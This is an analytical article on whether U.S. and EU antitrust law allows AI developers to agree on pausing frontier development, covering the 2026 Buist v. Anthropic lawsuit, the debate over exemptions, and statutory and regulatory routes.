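Without a law, the version with the least legal risk is also the least reliable. Felstead explains that an effective pause needs commitments, a duty to notify the others, verification and consequences for defecting. These same features would prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are, which a plaintiff under section 1 has to do. Companies that fix prices usually meet in secret and write down as little as possible, whereas members of a pacing agreement would leave a signed contract, inspection reports and an escrow account holding their bonds.

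Felstead considers the shared auditor more defensible, particularly if the auditor is independent and the tests are objective and leave no room for discretion. But even with separate contracts, there could still be an agreement between the developers. If each contract took effect only once every other developer had signed the same one, each would know that the others were accepting the same restriction, as the film distributors did in 1939. The same problem would arise if an escrow agent collected sealed offers and announced the longest delay that every developer would accept.

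The difference between a unilateral decision and an agreement can be small. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI. OpenAI could stop competing by its own decision, but the rival would presumably have to consent to the assistance. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, concludes that carrying out the promise might create an illegal agreement to restrict output.

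Verification alone is much less risky. A developer can admit embedded evaluators without consulting its competitors, as Anthropic has done, and the evaluators can publish what they find. If the developers are in an assurance game, this evidence could be enough to make each willing to slow down independently. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would also need a penalty, which is much harder to arrange without an agreement. In either case, the developers would have to be careful about what the evaluators revealed, because exchanging plans such as future release dates can itself help competitors collude.

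### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also called xAI) in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent a nationwide class of subscribers. They claim the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They are asking for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

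The plaintiffs say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They describe Amodei's essay as the proposal and claim that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis confirmed their agreement the same day, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The following day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present this sequence as evidence that the companies knew about the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

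The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which closely follows the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are false. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Courts generally protect such requests even when competitors make them together and would profit from the result.

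The weakest part of the case is the evidence of an agreement to slow down. Amodei's only firm commitment in September was to admit outside evaluators. Musk replied "Dario is right", which expresses approval but is not a promise. Altman's remark about not waiting is somewhat weaker evidence when read in full. As quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, he was talking about beginning "the work of providing this confidence" in the safety of frontier AI. Lehane was likewise discussing joint work on safety. Amodei's request for a waiver could just as well mean that he thought the companies could not yet agree on anything.

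Tom's Hardware adds that the plaintiffs date the coordination from July, when leading labs signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The statement appears to be the employees' petition of that month. If so, individual employees signed it to ask for government action, and their signatures did not commit their companies.

The plaintiffs would also have to show that the alleged agreement caused them a loss. OpenAI's pauses followed its own security incidents, and METR found that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Even if development did slow, subscribers would have to estimate how good their chatbots would otherwise have been.

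The case could become stronger if the plaintiffs obtain internal documents, which they did not have when they sued. Records of the several weeks of meetings might show whether the companies discussed release dates or only security flaws. Later statements could also matter, such as the November proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that developers commit to a shared limit on how capable their models become. That proposal is much closer to an offer to restrict output than anything in the September exchange.

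No reported ruling has addressed whether the companies made an illegal agreement. Koenig (2026) reports that SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked arbitration, and that the plaintiffs opposed this on October 27. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on November 16 that the judge had rejected the attempt.

Another lawsuit seeks almost the opposite result. On November 12, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a California state court to stop the same four companies and Meta from developing or releasing new models. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies endanger public health. If the court ordered all five companies to stop, they could pause at the same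 time without having agreed to.

### Whether developers need an exemption

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver in September. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The best argument for some protection is that fear of a lawsuit can prevent even lawful cooperation. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems, but only models that were already public. Felstead suggests that concern about regulators may explain this limit. Testing unreleased models would be more useful, because developers could fix problems before release.

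Ferguson is suspicious of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in September. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He reasons that regulation protects established companies by making it more expensive for new ones to enter the market, and that an exemption could then let those established companies compete less hard with each other. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, likewise objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules behind a waiver.

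Other current and former officials say developers can already do genuine safety work together. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited any frontier developer with a concern to discuss it. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Lina Khan, who led the FTC before Ferguson, also considers existing law sufficient. OpenAI's Lehane said in September that the three companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety.

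These reassurances are of limited use to developers who want to pause together. Woodward alluded to a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. A legal analysis published by Mondaq distinguishes such exchanges from discussions of release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation, which are much closer to what antitrust law prohibits. An AI developer could rely on the 2014 approach to warn a rival about a way of bypassing a model's safeguards, but not to agree with that rival that neither would train a larger model.

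Kanter also said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". His real disagreement with supporters of a pause is over this claim. A company needs no agreement if it can be careful alone without losing its place to a careless competitor. If it can't, telling every company to be careful will not solve the problem, though a law that applied to all of them could.

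Some critics think safety is largely a pretext, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion has an economic basis. Suppose two developers would each spend $10 billion on a new model mainly to stop customers from switching to the other. If they agree not to build the models, each saves $10 billion and keeps its customers, who go without the better product. Companies that care only about profit might therefore sign the same agreement as companies that fear a catastrophe.

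Outsiders could learn more about the companies' motives from the terms of a pause than from their willingness to sign it. A group that wanted to protect its profits would prefer a pause that its members could extend and that also restrained new entrants. A group mainly worried about safety should be more willing to let an independent body end the pause and to spend the savings on safety research.

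The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) summarizes the views of antitrust experts with a range of political opinions. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law, but many wanted clearer guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long adopted anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) may prevent agencies and courts from weighing safety against competition, which would make it risky to rely on the rule of reason.

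### What each legal route would protect

Developers who wanted more certainty could pursue several routes, but most would protect joint safety work better than a joint pause.

| Route | Joint testing and warnings | A joint pause | Private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Reassurance from the Justice Department | Only if the department approves the plan | Still possible |
| New agency guidance | Reassurance from the agencies that issue it | Only if the guidance covers pauses | Still possible, though courts may give weight to the guidance |
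| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason and lower damages | Probably not covered | Still possible, with lower damages for covered work |
| Law requiring a pause | Not affected unless the law covers it | Protected | Blocked as far as the law requires the conduct |

To get a business review letter, companies describe their plan to the Justice Department before they carry it out. The department can reply that it does not intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suggests that developers may have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would leave them more uncertain and more worried about an investigation. A favorable letter states only the department's present intention, so the department could still sue later, and a state or a subscriber could sue at any time.

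The department can work quickly. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it promised to answer urgent requests within seven days, and it approved medical distributors' plans to cooperate on supplying more protective equipment. AI developers, however, would be asking for permission to restrict supply.

General guidance would help more companies. From 2000 until December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC had guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" in which the agencies presumed that an agreement was lawful. One zone covered collaborations with no more than 20% of a market. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as substitutes. Similar zones would do little for a pacing agreement, because it works best when every serious competitor joins, leaving none outside to provide a substitute.

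Ferguson dissented when the agencies voted to withdraw the guidelines, so he may support a replacement even though he opposes an exemption. The agencies have since opened a joint inquiry into the subject, and several respondents asked for protection for safety work among AI developers, according to Felstead. Woodward said in September that the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety. New guidance could specify when the agencies would apply the rule of reason to a pause, but courts would not have to follow it.

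Neither agency can protect developers from every antitrust plaintiff by issuing a waiver. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies pointed out that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to support gasoline prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity without approval under a statute. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could provide such approval. It gives companies a defense against antitrust claims if they acted under a voluntary agreement that the president approved to help provide for national defense. The main obstacle is political, since President Trump has rejected a slowdown.

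The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 protects some joint research. Courts must judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit any damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses. For example, if a joint project cost 20 million subscribers $1 a month each for six months, the companies would owe $120 million instead of triple damages of $360 million.

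Joint safety tests probably qualify under the Act, but a pause probably doesn't. The Act excludes agreements that restrict how members market, distribute or provide their products, and this would cover agreements to delay releases. It also excludes most agreements that restrict members' other research, so developers could not easily avoid the problem by pausing only training. Felstead proposes that Congress amend the Act to allow restrictions linked to specific dangers, if the process is transparent, time-limited and open to review.

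A narrower exemption would not solve this problem either. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill based on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The bill would exempt exchanges of "information or assistance" to reduce the risks of frontier models. Developers could then tell each other about failed tests, but they would still risk breaking antitrust law if they agreed to stop work in response.

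A statute that required developers to stop at a specified level of capability would remove most of the antitrust risk, because each company would be following the law rather than an agreement with its competitors. It would also bind American developers that refused to sign an agreement, though not Chinese developers with no business in the United States. Felstead calls action by Congress the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

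### European law

Developers that sell in several countries would have to satisfy more than one competition authority, and Brazil's case against the soy moratorium shows that an authority can challenge an agreement even when it has a public purpose. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement to pause AI research would quite directly limit technical development.

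In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the agreement. The case is not a close match for AI commitments, because the carmakers were holding back a technology that would have reduced harm, while AI developers would be trying to prevent harm. But it shows that the Commission can treat an agreement to limit technical development as a cartel even if the companies do not fix prices.

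European law provides for public benefits more explicitly than American law does. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors explain the four conditions under which a restrictive agreement can be lawful. The developers would have to prove that their agreement produces real benefits, goes no further than necessary, gives consumers a fair share of the benefits and leaves some competition in the market.

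The guidelines' chapter on sustainability is the most helpful to developers. It allows companies to count benefits to society if the customers disadvantaged by an agreement are among the people who benefit. AI users would benefit from any reduction in the risk of a catastrophe, but developers would still have to show that the reduction was large enough to make up for products improving more slowly. The guidelines also accept that an agreement can cover an entire industry if the companies in it continue to compete vigorously on at least one important aspect, such as price. The Commission's examples of sustainability goals include reducing pollution and protecting human rights but not preventing AI disasters, although the list is not exhaustive.

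The EU's exemption for joint research would be less useful, because it does not cover agreements to limit output. Under the sustainability chapter, however, an agreement between companies does not breach Article 101 if its only aim is to follow sufficiently precise requirements in a binding international treaty. If governments adopted a treaty capping training runs, and the Commission accepted that it served a sustainability goal, developers could coordinate to comply with the cap in Europe with much less legal risk than if they had chosen the cap themselves.
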